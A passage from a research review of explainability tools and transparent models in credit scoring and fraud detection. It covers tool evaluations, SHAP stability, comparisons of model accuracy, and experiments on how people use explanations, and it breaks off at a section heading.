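The most detailed evidence on commercial tools comes from FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research group, and two Stanford economists who also worked on the theory of targeted summaries. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), first published in 2022, evaluated tools from seven companies, including Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI, along with open-source versions of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. The evaluation used real borrowers, so there were no planted answers to check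 the tools against. The researchers could rank the tools against each other and against inputs picked at random, but they could not establish that any tool had found the true drivers.

The data came from one of the three national US credit bureaus and covered more than 600,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 or 2012. The researchers built a logistic regression and a small neural network with 44 inputs each, and boosted trees and a larger neural network with 652 inputs each. Four companies added their own models. All the models predicted whether an applicant would seriously default on a credit card within two years.

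For the test on refusal letters, the researchers drew 3,000 applicants whose risk the boosted trees estimated at above 10%, and treated them as refused. Each tool named four inputs as the drivers of each refusal. Five companies took part in this task and the researchers ran four open-source versions, for a total of nine sets of answers.

Blattner, Stark and colleagues ran two tests of fidelity, their term for something close to faithfulness. In the nearest-neighbour test, they looked for another applicant who closely matched a refused applicant on the four named inputs, and checked whether the model would refuse that person too. If the model approved many such neighbours, something other than the four inputs must have affected the decision. In the perturbation test, they changed the four inputs, in the applicant's favour where possible, and measured how far the estimated risk fell. They repeated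 both tests with four random inputs, and also repeated the perturbation test with the inputs most closely correlated with the named ones.

| Method, on the complex models | Neighbours the model approved | Change in estimated risk | Applicants approved after the change | Share of models where the named inputs beat correlated ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values (4 sets of answers) | 4% | −4 points | 13% | 100% |
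| SHAP, all versions (6 sets) | 9% | −3 points | 11% | 96% |
| LIME (3 sets) | 28% | +1 point | 3% | 56% |
| Four random inputs | 33% | 0 points | 2% | |

The best tools clearly did better than chance, since the model refused 96% of the neighbours they identified, compared with 67% for random inputs. LIME did only slightly better than chance on that test, and changing the inputs it identified raised the risk on average. The tools differed less on the simple models.

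Much of the gap depended on how a tool sorted its numbers. The four best sets of answers listed the inputs with the largest positive SHAP values, which were those that raised the applicant's estimated risk most. The other two SHAP versions sorted by size and ignored the sign, so a clean payment record that greatly lowered the risk could appear among the reasons for refusal. The model approved roughly a fifth of the neighbours these two versions pointed to. Their SHAP values may have been accurate, but their lists included inputs with large effects in either direction, and the lender needed to know which inputs had counted against the applicant.

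Two of the three LIME versions also ignored the sign, so the evaluation can't separate LIME's weakness from the effect of sorting by the wrong rule. The rule probably also helps explain why the risk rose in the perturbation test. A clean payment record can't improve, and the main version of the test sometimes changed an input unfavourably when no favourable change was possible.

Both tests have weaknesses. An input that the model never uses can pass the nearest-neighbour test if it is closely correlated with inputs the model uses, because people who share it will also tend to be refused. The perturbation test would catch this, because changing the unused input would not change the output. But that test changes inputs one at a time, so it may run the model on impossible applicants, such as someone with no payments 30 days late and two payments 90 days late. It also resembles how SHAP works,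 which may give SHAP an advantage.

Even with the best tool, changing the four named inputs led to approval for only 15% of refused applicants. Blattner, Stark and colleagues attribute this partly to the models having several hundred inputs, each with a small weight, and partly to some applicants' risk being far above the cut-off. They also asked companies for changes that could get each applicant approved within a year. Some companies used trial and error, starting with the inputs that had the largest SHAP values, while others used algorithms that search for counterfactuals. For complex models, the suggested changes often failed unless they were numerous or larger than those people in the data normally made.

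### Agreement between tools and correlated inputs

The evaluation also measured consistency, meaning how much different tools agreed on the inputs driving the same model. Tools that did well on the fidelity tests named many of the same drivers, and had little in common with the tools that did badly. So when two tools disagree, one of them may be poor, in which case a bank that averaged their answers would get a less accurate explanation than the better tool gives on its own.

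The good tools still disagreed somewhat, especially on complex models. FinRegLab's overview of the findings, *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), attributes this partly to the many closely correlated inputs in those models. For example, one tool might name payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late. The tools agreed substantially more when the researchers grouped such inputs into a broader category like delinquency.

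Some increase in agreement is inevitable with fewer categories. Two random lists of four inputs out of 652 would share 0.02 inputs on average, while two random lists of four groups out of 20 would share 0.8 groups. Agreement on groups is therefore weaker evidence than the same level of agreement on single inputs. It may still be enough for a refusal letter, where "late payments" is more useful to the applicant than the exact number of days. But a validator who suspects an error in one field needs to know whether the model uses that field, and can't tell from the group name.

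FinRegLab could not test the wording of letters because the bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs, and few of the companies offered to turn inputs into standard reasons. A lender can also lose accuracy at that stage, since it has to reduce hundreds of inputs to four phrases.

### Finding the cause of a disparity without being able to fix it

In the fair-lending test, the companies had to name the inputs most responsible for differences between the model's results for Black and Hispanic applicants and those for non-Hispanic white applicants. The researchers estimated ethnicity from names and addresses. For some tools, giving both groups the same distribution of the named inputs considerably reduced the disparity. Other tools did no better than choosing inputs at random.

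Two sets of recommendations involved removing those inputs from the model. In a workshop paper from the same project, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) reported that this did not significantly improve fairness and considerably reduced accuracy. Automated searches through many possible models, in some cases with fairness as an explicit training goal, found better combinations of fairness and accuracy.

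The tools may still have named the right inputs, because a model retrained without them can recover much of the same information from the hundreds that remain. The explanation describes only the model before the inputs were removed, so a bank that wants a fairer model should measure the disparity again after every change, however reliable its explanation tool is.

In the model-risk task, tools had to identify what drove a model's behaviour overall and what changed when the researchers applied it to data from another period. Again, some tools accounted for a large part of the change, and others did no better than random inputs. No tool was best at all three regulatory tasks.

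A lender can't use the evaluation to choose a supplier, because the researchers hid which company produced which result and changed the labels between chapters. The models had also gone through much less testing and revision than a lender's would. But a bank could use the method by running the nearest-neighbour and perturbation tests on its own model and tool, without knowing the model's true drivers.

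### Running SHAP twice on the same applicant

SHAP software often compares an applicant with a random sample of other people, because using everyone would take too long. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much the result depends on that sample. They trained several types of model on four public datasets, two of them about credit. They then ran SHAP five times on each case, using the same model but a different sample of 100 people each time.

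In one example from German Credit, a neural network was highly confident that an applicant was a bad risk. One run gave loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three factors. Another gave savings, checking account status and credit history. The two lists share no factors, and a lender could have sent either one.

That example is extreme. For the same type of neural network, the leading factor kept first place in about 96% to 97% of runs on German Credit as a whole. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers with ten inputs, the leading factor differed in 43% of comparisons between two runs. Choosing the 100 people more carefully reduced this to 32%.

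The attributions themselves hardly changed between runs. Almost no pair of runs differed in numerical distance by more than a benchmark that Hwang and colleagues had built from random explanations. But small changes can reorder factors of similar size. If one run gives 4.1 points to debt and 4.0 to income, and the next gives 4.0 and 4.1, an applicant will get a different main reason even though a validator who looks at the numbers will see no problem. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found in simulations that rankings were more stable when the attributions of different inputs were further apart.

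Explanations generally varied more for borderline cases, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations of several types of model were less stable for confident predictions. Lenders therefore can't assume that only marginal refusals need a second run of the explanation tool.

One common remedy replaces the random sample with a summary of the reference group, made by K-means clustering. Repeated runs then agree much more closely. But on Give Me Some Credit, the top three factors usually differed from those SHAP gave with the full reference group. For a decision tree, 89% of the comparisons exceeded Hwang and colleagues' benchmark for disagreement, against 6% for a random sample. The summary makes the results more stable but changes what they measure, because SHAP now compares the applicant with artificial averages instead of actual borrowers.

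A lender could also fix the random numbers so that the software always draws the same 100 people. Every run would then give the same letter, but this would only hide the variation. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the rankings vary. Computing time is an obstacle, since a single run on 9,000 applicants took about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

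Those costs and the largest variations come from general-purpose versions of SHAP, and the figures of 43% and 32% come from a neural network. Lenders with tree-based models can use TreeSHAP, which is faster and doesn't sample combinations of inputs. One version of TreeSHAP also needs no separate sample of people, so it gives the same result every time.

### Rare defaults and retrained fraud models

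An explanation can also change because the model or the data change. Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan studied UK residential mortgages from 2016 to 2020 and made defaults progressively rarer in the data. LIME and SHAP explanations both became less stable as defaults became rarer, and two public credit datasets gave similar results. This matters for mortgages and loans to large companies, where defaults are rare. In a portfolio of 10,000 loans with a 1% default rate, a model has only 100 defaults to learn from. A bank that tests its explanation tool on a balanced sample, with as many defaulters as good borrowers, is likely to overestimate how stable the explanations will be in practice.

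*When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (Uddin, 2026) compared explanations of boosted trees and three kinds of neural network, including an LSTM, which processes a card's transactions in order. The data were 590,540 card transactions from a public dataset. Uddin trained each model on earlier transactions, tested it on later ones and explained its predictions for 1,000 fraudulent and 1,000 legitimate payments. TreeSHAP explained the trees, and Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference cases, explained the neural networks.

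To test faithfulness, Uddin replaced the ten highest-ranked of 445 inputs with values from random transactions. For fraudulent payments, this removed 56% of the difference between the payment's score and the average reference score in the boosted trees, and 38% in the LSTM. Replacing ten random inputs removed only about 2%. The tools had found inputs that mattered, but an investigator who saw the top ten reasons for an alert would still miss nearly half of what produced it in the trees, and more than half in the LSTM.

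The stability results depended on what changed.

| Source of change | Boosted trees | LSTM | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model with different random numbers | 0.907 | 0.951 | Agreement of importance rankings, where 1 is identical |
| Running the explanation tool again | No variation | 0.990 | Correlation of attributions |
| Adding noise of 1% to continuous inputs | 0.654 | 0.997 | Overlap of the top ten inputs, where 1 is identical |

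TreeSHAP gave the same answer on every run, but about two of its top ten inputs changed when Uddin slightly altered the transaction. The explanations may still be correct, because different inputs can drive the model's output for payments just above and just below one of the trees' thresholds. A smoother explanation would be more stable but less faithful to the model.

An earlier version of the study, from April 2026, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It reported a ranking agreement of 0.991 for the trees and 0.496 for the LSTM, and advised banks to rely on the trees' explanations in their regulatory documents. It used a different explanation tool for the LSTM and defined stability differently, as agreement between rankings from different samples of transactions. Uddin now says the earlier conclusion about the LSTM no longer holds. Readers of a validation report therefore learn little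 from the word "stable" unless the report also names the explanation tool and what the bank varied when testing it.

Stable explanations were also a poor guide to a model's accuracy. The LSTM had the most reproducible explanations after retraining, but it was the least accurate of the four models at detecting fraud. Uddin tried to improve detection by combining the LSTM and the trees according to how much their explanations agreed, and found no detectable gain over the trees alone.

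### Earlier experiments on instability, disagreement and hidden cues

Researchers had noticed these problems outside finance years before. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola looked for small changes to an input that produced large changes in its explanation. They divided the change in the explanation by the change in the input and took the largest ratio they could find near each case. Explanations often changed a great deal between nearly identical cases, especially with methods that work by altering inputs, such as LIME and SHAP. Later work has separated the causes that a single ratio combines. Uddin's noise test is close to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's, while Hwang and colleagues keep the input fixed and vary only the reference sample.

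For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, which first appeared in 2022, Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists and compared the inputs that different explanation methods ranked highest for the same prediction. The methods often disagreed, and the practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. FinRegLab's evaluation partly addresses this problem. It tested which tools better predicted the model's behaviour, and found that much of the remaining disagreement was between closely related inputs. Even when tools agree, they may be inaccurate, because they can make the same mistake.

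A different experiment is more relevant to a validator looking for an unknown fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues planted false cues in training images so that models would learn to rely on them. Their data were not financial, and included medical scans and photographs of dogs. They then checked whether explanations would reveal the cue to someone who didn't know what it was. The methods they tested were ineffective at this, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a slight background blur. Some attribution methods also suggested that a model relied on a false cue when it did not.

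This limits what one can conclude from LIME's success with the word "Posting", which anyone could see had nothing to do with religion. A credit model might rely on a pattern of missing values caused by one branch filling in forms differently. An attribution would list several ordinary fields, such as income and time in the job, and a validator who didn't already suspect the branch would see nothing odd. A validator who did suspect it could compare scores with and without the missing values, and would hardly need the attribution.

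These experiments all assume the model owner is honest, but an owner can manipulate explanations to hide what a model does, as Slack and colleagues showed for LIME and SHAP in 2019.

### From planted answers to real portfolios

A simulation includes an outcome for every applicant, but a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. This is the main reason outcomes were missing for 45% of applicants in FinRegLab's training data. A tool can explain a model's output for those applicants, but nobody can check whether the pattern it finds reflects their actual risk. Tests that use only simulated borrowers with known outcomes leave out the refused applicants, to whom the lender owes an explanation.

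Researchers also decide how many inputs their simulated applicants have and how strongly the inputs overlap. The gap between good and bad tools in the FinRegLab evaluation was wider for complex models, so a test with ten inputs that barely overlap could make a poor tool look adequate. If a tool finds the planted driver in 90 out of 100 simulated models, a bank can't expect it to explain 90% of the bank's refusals correctly, because the researchers chose the mix of easy and hard cases.

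A bank can test an explanation tool under conditions closer to its own by planting a fault in a copy of its real data. It could add an invented field that reveals the outcome for a small group of past borrowers, retrain the model and ask a validator who doesn't know about the field to use the tool to look for problems. If the validator misses the fault, the bank has little reason to trust the same process when it finds no problems with the other inputs. Finding the fault shows that the validator and the tool can detect one of that size and kind, but a real fault may be spread over dozens of fields or affect borrowers who are not in the data.

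## Comparisons of transparent and complex models on financial data

A lender could avoid many of the faults in explanation tools by using a model that people can read directly. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known argument for this. Her argument is partly logical and partly depends on how much accuracy a lender would lose, which researchers have measured on several loan datasets.

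### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that if an explanation always matched the model, the lender could make decisions with the explanation and would not need the model. An explanation that matches the model for only 90% of applicants is wrong for the other 10%, and an applicant has no way to tell whether their explanation is wrong.

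Even if an explanation model matched every output of the original model, it could still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Because both inputs are correlated with race, an explanation model could imitate the original fairly well with a rule about race. A judge who read that rule would wrongly conclude that the original model used race.

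The dilemma applies most directly to LIME and other surrogates. It applies less to counterfactuals, because a lender can confirm one by running the model once. But a counterfactual covers only one change for one applicant, so it cannot replace the model or reveal much about it.

Rudin also disputes that complex models are usually more accurate. When the inputs have clear meanings, as income and missed payments do, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and then correcting the data led to significant improvements.

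When the number of past loans is limited, many different models fit the data almost equally well. Rudin argues that a large enough set of such models probably includes a readable one. This is a good reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular portfolio.

Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The strict rule would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. This ban is narrower than the general ban on complex models that Blattner, Nelson and Spiess proved can be inefficient. The weaker rule would make firms report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, so that a supervisor could see how much accuracy the complexity adds.

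### The FICO challenge

Rudin's main evidence from credit is a 2018 contest run by FICO, the US credit-scoring company. Entrants received about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines, with 23 facts about each applicant, and predicted who would fall at least 90 days behind within two years. According to Rudin, FICO told them to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team built a transparent model instead. The team expected most algorithms to perform almost equally well because all 23 inputs were already meaningful (*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, 2018).

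In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared their transparent model with other models. Their model sorts the inputs into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history, estimates the risk from each group with a small scoring model, and combines the ten estimates with a final formula. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The transparent model scored 0.806, and the best boosted trees and the best neural network each scored 0.800. Results varied by about 0.025 between the ten rounds of testing, so the three models performed about equally well.

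The boosted trees scored 0.782 on the original inputs and reached 0.800 only after the researchers divided each input into ranges. Boosted trees normally learn their own thresholds, so a gain this large may mean the researchers hadn't tuned them well on the original inputs.

FICO scored entries on how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who couldn't see the model's prediction, and on how long they took to read, so accuracy did not decide the contest. NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge* reports that IBM Research came first and a New York University team second. Rudin's team won a separate recognition award. The contest is good evidence that a transparent model can match complex ones on a small, tidy dataset. However, about half of the borrowers in the dataset defaulted, and they had gone through a screening that FICO did not describe,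 so they were unlike an ordinary lender's customers.

### How transparent models work

A traditional scorecard can come from expert judgement or from rounding the weights of a logistic regression, but rounding tends to make it less accurate. RiskSLIM, which Rudin helped to develop, searches directly for the best whole-number points. It allows from −10 to 10 points for each input and minimises the prediction error plus a penalty λ for every input it uses, so a higher λ gives a shorter scorecard.

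Small optimal trees and rule lists use the same principle. The software minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With a penalty of λ = 0.01 per rule, the method adds a rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Ordinary tree software chooses one split at a time without looking ahead, and Rudin notes that it may use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate. Finding the best short list of rules is computationally hard, but the CORELS algorithm did it in under a minute on criminal records from Florida. Its three rules predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors.

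A generalised additive model replaces each fixed weight in a logistic regression with a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

An explainable boosting machine (EBM), which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) traces to Microsoft Research, uses small trees to build a curve showing how each input affects risk. For example, card use might barely affect the risk up to 30% of the limit and then raise it steeply. In the procedure that *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* describes, the software fits a tree to one input, updates the remaining errors and moves on to the next input, for as many as ten thousand rounds. It then adds up each input's trees to produce a curve that a bank can print.

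Separate curves can't represent interactions. If an additive model matched the earlier two-sign loan model for all other applicants, it would give an applicant with both signs a risk of 27% instead of 50%. EBMs can correct this by including an extra term for the pair of inputs, which the bank can print as a grid.

A lender can also require a model's predicted risk to move in the expected direction as an input changes. Chen and colleagues did this by adding risk points in steps. One of their inputs is a summary score on which higher is safer. An applicant gets 0.768 risk points for a score below 81, another 0.595 if it is below 76, another 0.748 below 71 and another 0.782 below 64. No step can have negative points, so a worse score can never lower the predicted risk. Software for boosted trees can impose a similar constraint by restricting the splits and the numbers in the final groups. But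 the constrained model may still have hundreds of trees, so nobody can read it like a scorecard.

### Accuracy in recent comparisons

*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* compared three models on loans from Lending Club, a US platform where individuals lent to one another. It trained the models on loans up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) used card accounts from Taiwan. Two other comparisons are less specific to finance. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) covers 24 real datasets of many kinds, and *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) is a direct response to Rudin.

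| Source | Data | AUC of transparent model | AUC of complex model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* | Lending Club | EBM 0.674, logistic regression 0.665 | Boosted trees 0.669 |
| Kanziga and colleagues | Taiwan cards | Logistic regression 0.719 | Boosted trees 0.775 |
| *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* | 24 real datasets, average | EBM 0.908 | Boosted trees 0.909 |
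| *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* | General comparison | Additive model 0.900 | Black box 0.917 |

Plain logistic regression had the largest shortfall, on the Taiwan data, while EBMs performed about as well as boosted trees. Kanziga and colleagues did not test an EBM, so their gap of 0.056 applies to one old method and not to transparent models in general. On Lending Club the EBM scored 0.006 higher, but the researchers had not tuned the models extensively, and a difference that small could easily reverse.

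*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* presents the strongest evidence against Rudin. The additive model scored 0.017 lower than the black box, a real difference, and a predictor built from SHAP explanations of the black box scored 0.895, almost as high as the additive model. The paper concludes that an accurate black box with explanations works well. But the predictor's score measures how much predictive information the explanations contain on average. A refused applicant needs the reasons for one decision, and the reasons given could still be wrong.

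Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much predictive performance boosted trees lose when their predictions are forced to move in the expected direction as an input changes. On five public credit datasets, the constraint reduced AUC by between almost zero and 2.9% in relative terms. The loss was typically below 0.2% on the large datasets and 2% to 3% on smaller ones where the constraint covered many inputs. The two largest datasets also had the fewest inputs, ten and eight, so the results can't separate the effect of more borrowers from that of fewer inputs. None of the five datasets resembles the data of a bank with a million borrowers and 600 inputs.

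There is less evidence on fraud. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started from a transparent equation and simplified it in stages. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a model catches most frauds without flagging many honest customers. On 151,112 records of online accounts, where guessing would score 0.094, the equation scored 0.647. A rule that kept only the direction of each effect scored 0.639, but a points card scored 0.333. The card split every numerical input at its median instead of searching for better thresholds, so a carefully built scorecard should do better. The researchers did not test boosted trees, so their results do not show how much performance is lost by choosing a transparent model over a complex one.

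### What a small gap is worth

Suppose a lender has 100,000 applicants, 5% of whom would default. It approves the 80,000 its model rates safest, lends each $10,000 and loses $6,000 on every default. Suppose also that the risk scores of defaulters and good borrowers follow bell curves of the same width.

Raising the model's AUC from 0.78 to 0.79 reduces the number of approved borrowers who default from about 2,146 to about 2,058. The 88 avoided defaults save the lender about $530,000 on $800 million of lending. The lender could instead keep the number of defaults the same and approve nearly 1,200 more people.

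A gap of 0.001, like the one between the EBM and the boosted trees on the 24 datasets, would correspond to about nine defaults. Chance alone would typically change the total by about 45. A gap as large as the one on the Taiwan data would correspond to about 460 defaults, or $2.7 million.

Whether a saving of $530,000 justifies a complex model depends on what the lender spends on testing and explaining it. A lender with a hundred times as many applicants would save $53 million, while its testing costs would grow much less. The largest lenders therefore have the strongest financial reason to use complex models, though their mistakes also affect the most people.

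### Large gains and unusual data

Some studies report bigger gains from complex models than these. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* cites research by Alonso and Carbó in which machine learning could reduce a bank's capital requirements by 12.4% to 17%. Kanziga and colleagues cite a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which combinations of many models consistently gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC. Both results count against relying on traditional models, but an EBM might achieve much of the same gain.

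Complex models could have a larger advantage on unusual data. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed a developer whose bank in Asia scored customers partly on how often they logged in to its app and used cash machines. The developer reported that the black-box model had expanded the bank's card base by 40%. The bank had changed both its data and its type of model, and the account includes no transparent model built on the same data, so it does not show how much of the growth required a black box.

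Hybrid models try to keep most of the transparency. Kanziga and colleagues start with a logistic regression and let boosted trees correct its errors. On the Taiwan data, this scored 0.776, just above boosted trees alone. For each person, they calculate

logistic estimate / (logistic estimate + size of the correction)

and class the prediction as driven by machine learning if the result is below 0.7. On survey data from four East African countries, where the model predicted who had a bank account, rural people fell into this opaque class more often than urban people, by 18 percentage points. People with at most primary education did so more often than the better educated, by 32 points.

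The formula may explain part of that gap. A 5-point correction counts as minor if the logistic estimate is 60%, because the ratio is 0.92, but it makes the prediction opaque if the estimate is 10%, because the ratio falls to 0.67. Predictions for groups that seldom have bank accounts will therefore tend to look more opaque. A lender that uses such a hybrid should still check for which groups it can explain its decisions least well.

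### Readable models with bad rules

A transparent model can still have too many terms to read. The Lending Club data had 87 inputs, which could form 3,741 pairs. In the EBM, one pair term implied that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans. A validator who checked only the separate curves for income and loan size would have missed this, because both sloped as expected. In this case, simplifying the model lost little accuracy. Including nine pairs improved one measure of accuracy by at most 0.4%, and an EBM with only 20 inputs had an AUC of 0.672, against 0.674 with all 87.

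Shortening a model can also make a bad input more important. In the fraud equation that Lumadjeng and colleagues studied, the field for the customer's sex had almost no influence, with an exponent of 0.01 compared with 0.56 for the number of accounts sharing an internet address. The points card gave it 1 point out of 9 because every input had to get at least one. In the simplest version, which counted conditions, the bank would flag an account only if all four were true. One condition was that the sex field equalled 1, so customers of the other sex could never be flagged. Anyone reading the rule could see this, but a postcode that stood in for ethnicity would be much harder to notice.

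### Accuracy, explainability and compliance

Firms weigh explainability against other factors as well as accuracy. Evite and colleagues asked twenty finance professionals to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to explain their rankings. Most treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions. Ease of understanding determined whether colleagues would use a system. One developer showed SHAP charts to a business team that was used to regression coefficients, and the team couldn't follow the charts.

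Two interviewees said that European banking authorities do not allow black boxes such as neural networks or complex boosted trees in decisions. This conflicts with the practice of banks at the ECB's workshops, which mainly used tree-based models for credit scoring. A bank that believes there is a ban may choose a simple model without measuring how much better a complex one would perform. How common this belief is cannot be estimated from these interviews, because the researchers found participants through their own networks, mostly in Europe, and did no statistical analysis of the rankings.

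### What public data cannot show

Most of these comparisons use the same few public datasets, which differ from a bank's own records in ways that could favour either transparent or complex models. Researchers have already cleaned these datasets and reduced them to a few meaningful inputs. Rudin expects simple models to do well under these conditions. Koklev's datasets have between 8 and 64 inputs, while the complex models in FinRegLab's evaluation had 652. However, on the proprietary credit-bureau files that Blattner and colleagues used, a linear regression on all the variables came close to boosted trees.

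Some public datasets also make prediction look easier than it is. Lumadjeng and colleagues' loan equation scored 0.886 on the precision–recall measure, while the EBM in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* scored 0.352 on loans from the same platform. The equation relied on total interest received and the time since the last payment, which a lender can't know when someone applies. In the card-fraud data, the inputs are anonymous mathematical combinations of the original fields, so an investigator couldn't interpret even a three-line rule.

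In four of Koklev's five datasets, old and new cases are randomly split between training and testing, so the results can't show which kind of model holds up better when the economy changes. A bank can test this on its own portfolio by training an EBM and boosted trees on the same older loans, using only facts known at application, and comparing their losses on newer loans.

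## Experiments with people who read the explanations

Researchers give people explanations and record what they decide, because tests on software can show whether an explanation matches a model but not what a loan officer or a refused applicant will conclude from it. In most of these experiments, explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right decisions from wrong ones. A few explanation formats helped, but mostly with one kind of error or when the model was already right.

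### Four outcomes that experiments measure

A claim that an explanation "helped users" can refer to any of four outcomes, and a good result on one can hide a bad result on another.

| Outcome | Typical measure | How a good result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | People call the explanation clear, helpful or sufficient | A clear explanation may be false |
| Trust | People feel confident or follow the model's advice | The advice may be wrong |
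| Ability to predict the model | People guess its output for a new case | The output may be predictable and wrong |
| Ability to catch errors | People reject wrong outputs | Someone who rejects everything catches every error |

People over-rely on a model when they follow it even though it is wrong. To measure this over-reliance, researchers need cases where the model makes mistakes, and they also need to check that people still accept its correct outputs.

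### Readable models and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reported an influential early experiment on models that people could read directly. People recruited online estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a linear formula that had either two or eight inputs. Some participants saw the formula's weights, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

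People who saw the weights of the two-input formula were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions on ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw the eight-input formula as a black box. Following it more closely would have improved their own predictions, because the formula was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't. A repeat with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same results. A two-input formula is about as readable as a model can be, so the readable models that Rudin recommends don't guarantee that a loan officer will notice a mistake.

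Specialists can misread explanations too. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and a tool for generalised additive models, and surveyed 197 others. They found that data scientists often trusted the tools too much and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. A validator who misreads a SHAP chart can approve a faulty model even when the chart is accurate.

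### Customers who check a credit decision

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority published a much larger experiment on lending, *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 8,860 UK adults online and asked each to imagine being the applicant in five credit applications. Participants either accepted or challenged the algorithm's decision each time, and earned money for correct answers. The researchers based the decisions on a small decision tree that they had fitted to real credit files.

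Two of the five decisions were correct and three were wrongful refusals. In one of these refusals, the lender's data included a debt-collection account that the applicant didn't have. In another, the algorithm used only debt-collection accounts and left out an income of £180,000. In the third, it left out relevant facts such as an income of £280,000.

All participants saw the applicant's profile and one of four explanations. The data list contained every fact available to the algorithm, used or not, with its source and the average among past applicants. The factor list contained only the facts the algorithm considered, with the importance of each and the direction of its effect. A third explanation combined elements of both lists, and a fourth added the exact decision rule.

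| Share of participants who | Data list | Factor list | Combined | Combined, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged the reliance on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the failure to consider relevant facts | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Could name the most important factor | 67% | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Felt able to challenge a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

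People who saw the factor list learned more about the algorithm and were more confident, but fewer of them challenged its faulty logic. Even fewer challenged it when they also saw the exact rule. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who know the rule check whether the lender followed it instead of asking whether it makes sense, though they did not design the experiment to test this. Explanations of factors helped slightly with wrong data, the only error that participants could confirm by comparing two entries.

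Of the people given the data list, 94% accepted the one correct refusal, so they were not simply objecting to every refusal. But both cases of faulty logic involved unusually high incomes. The data list put the applicant's income beside the average for past applicants, so it may have helped mainly by drawing attention to income. "Wrong" meant only that the decision differed from the researchers' own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. Because every group received an explanation, the experiment can't show whether any of the four explanations is better than no explanation.

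The results still matter for laws that give people explanations so that they can contest decisions. People who saw the data list judged 82% of all decisions correctly, compared with 75% for people who saw the exact rule. But only 62% of the people who saw the data list thought it gave enough information, compared with 74% to 78% for the other three explanations, so a lender that surveyed these customers would have dropped it.

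Robo-advisers recommend financial products automatically. Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023) studied robo-adviser explanations that list the customer characteristics behind a recommendation. According to the summary in *Agentic AI* (2026), these explanations sometimes increased trust without improving people's understanding of the recommendation.

Explanations can also make people willing to pay more for advice. In the experiment reported in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), participants received free investment advice until day 14, the last day, when they had to say what they would pay for it. People who had received a general explanation of the adviser, or information about its performance, offered significantly more than people who had received no explanation. The increase was only borderline significant for explanations based on individual features.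 People may be just as willing to pay for bad advice if it comes with a convincing explanation, so higher offers are weak evidence that a firm's explanations work.

### Fraud analysts

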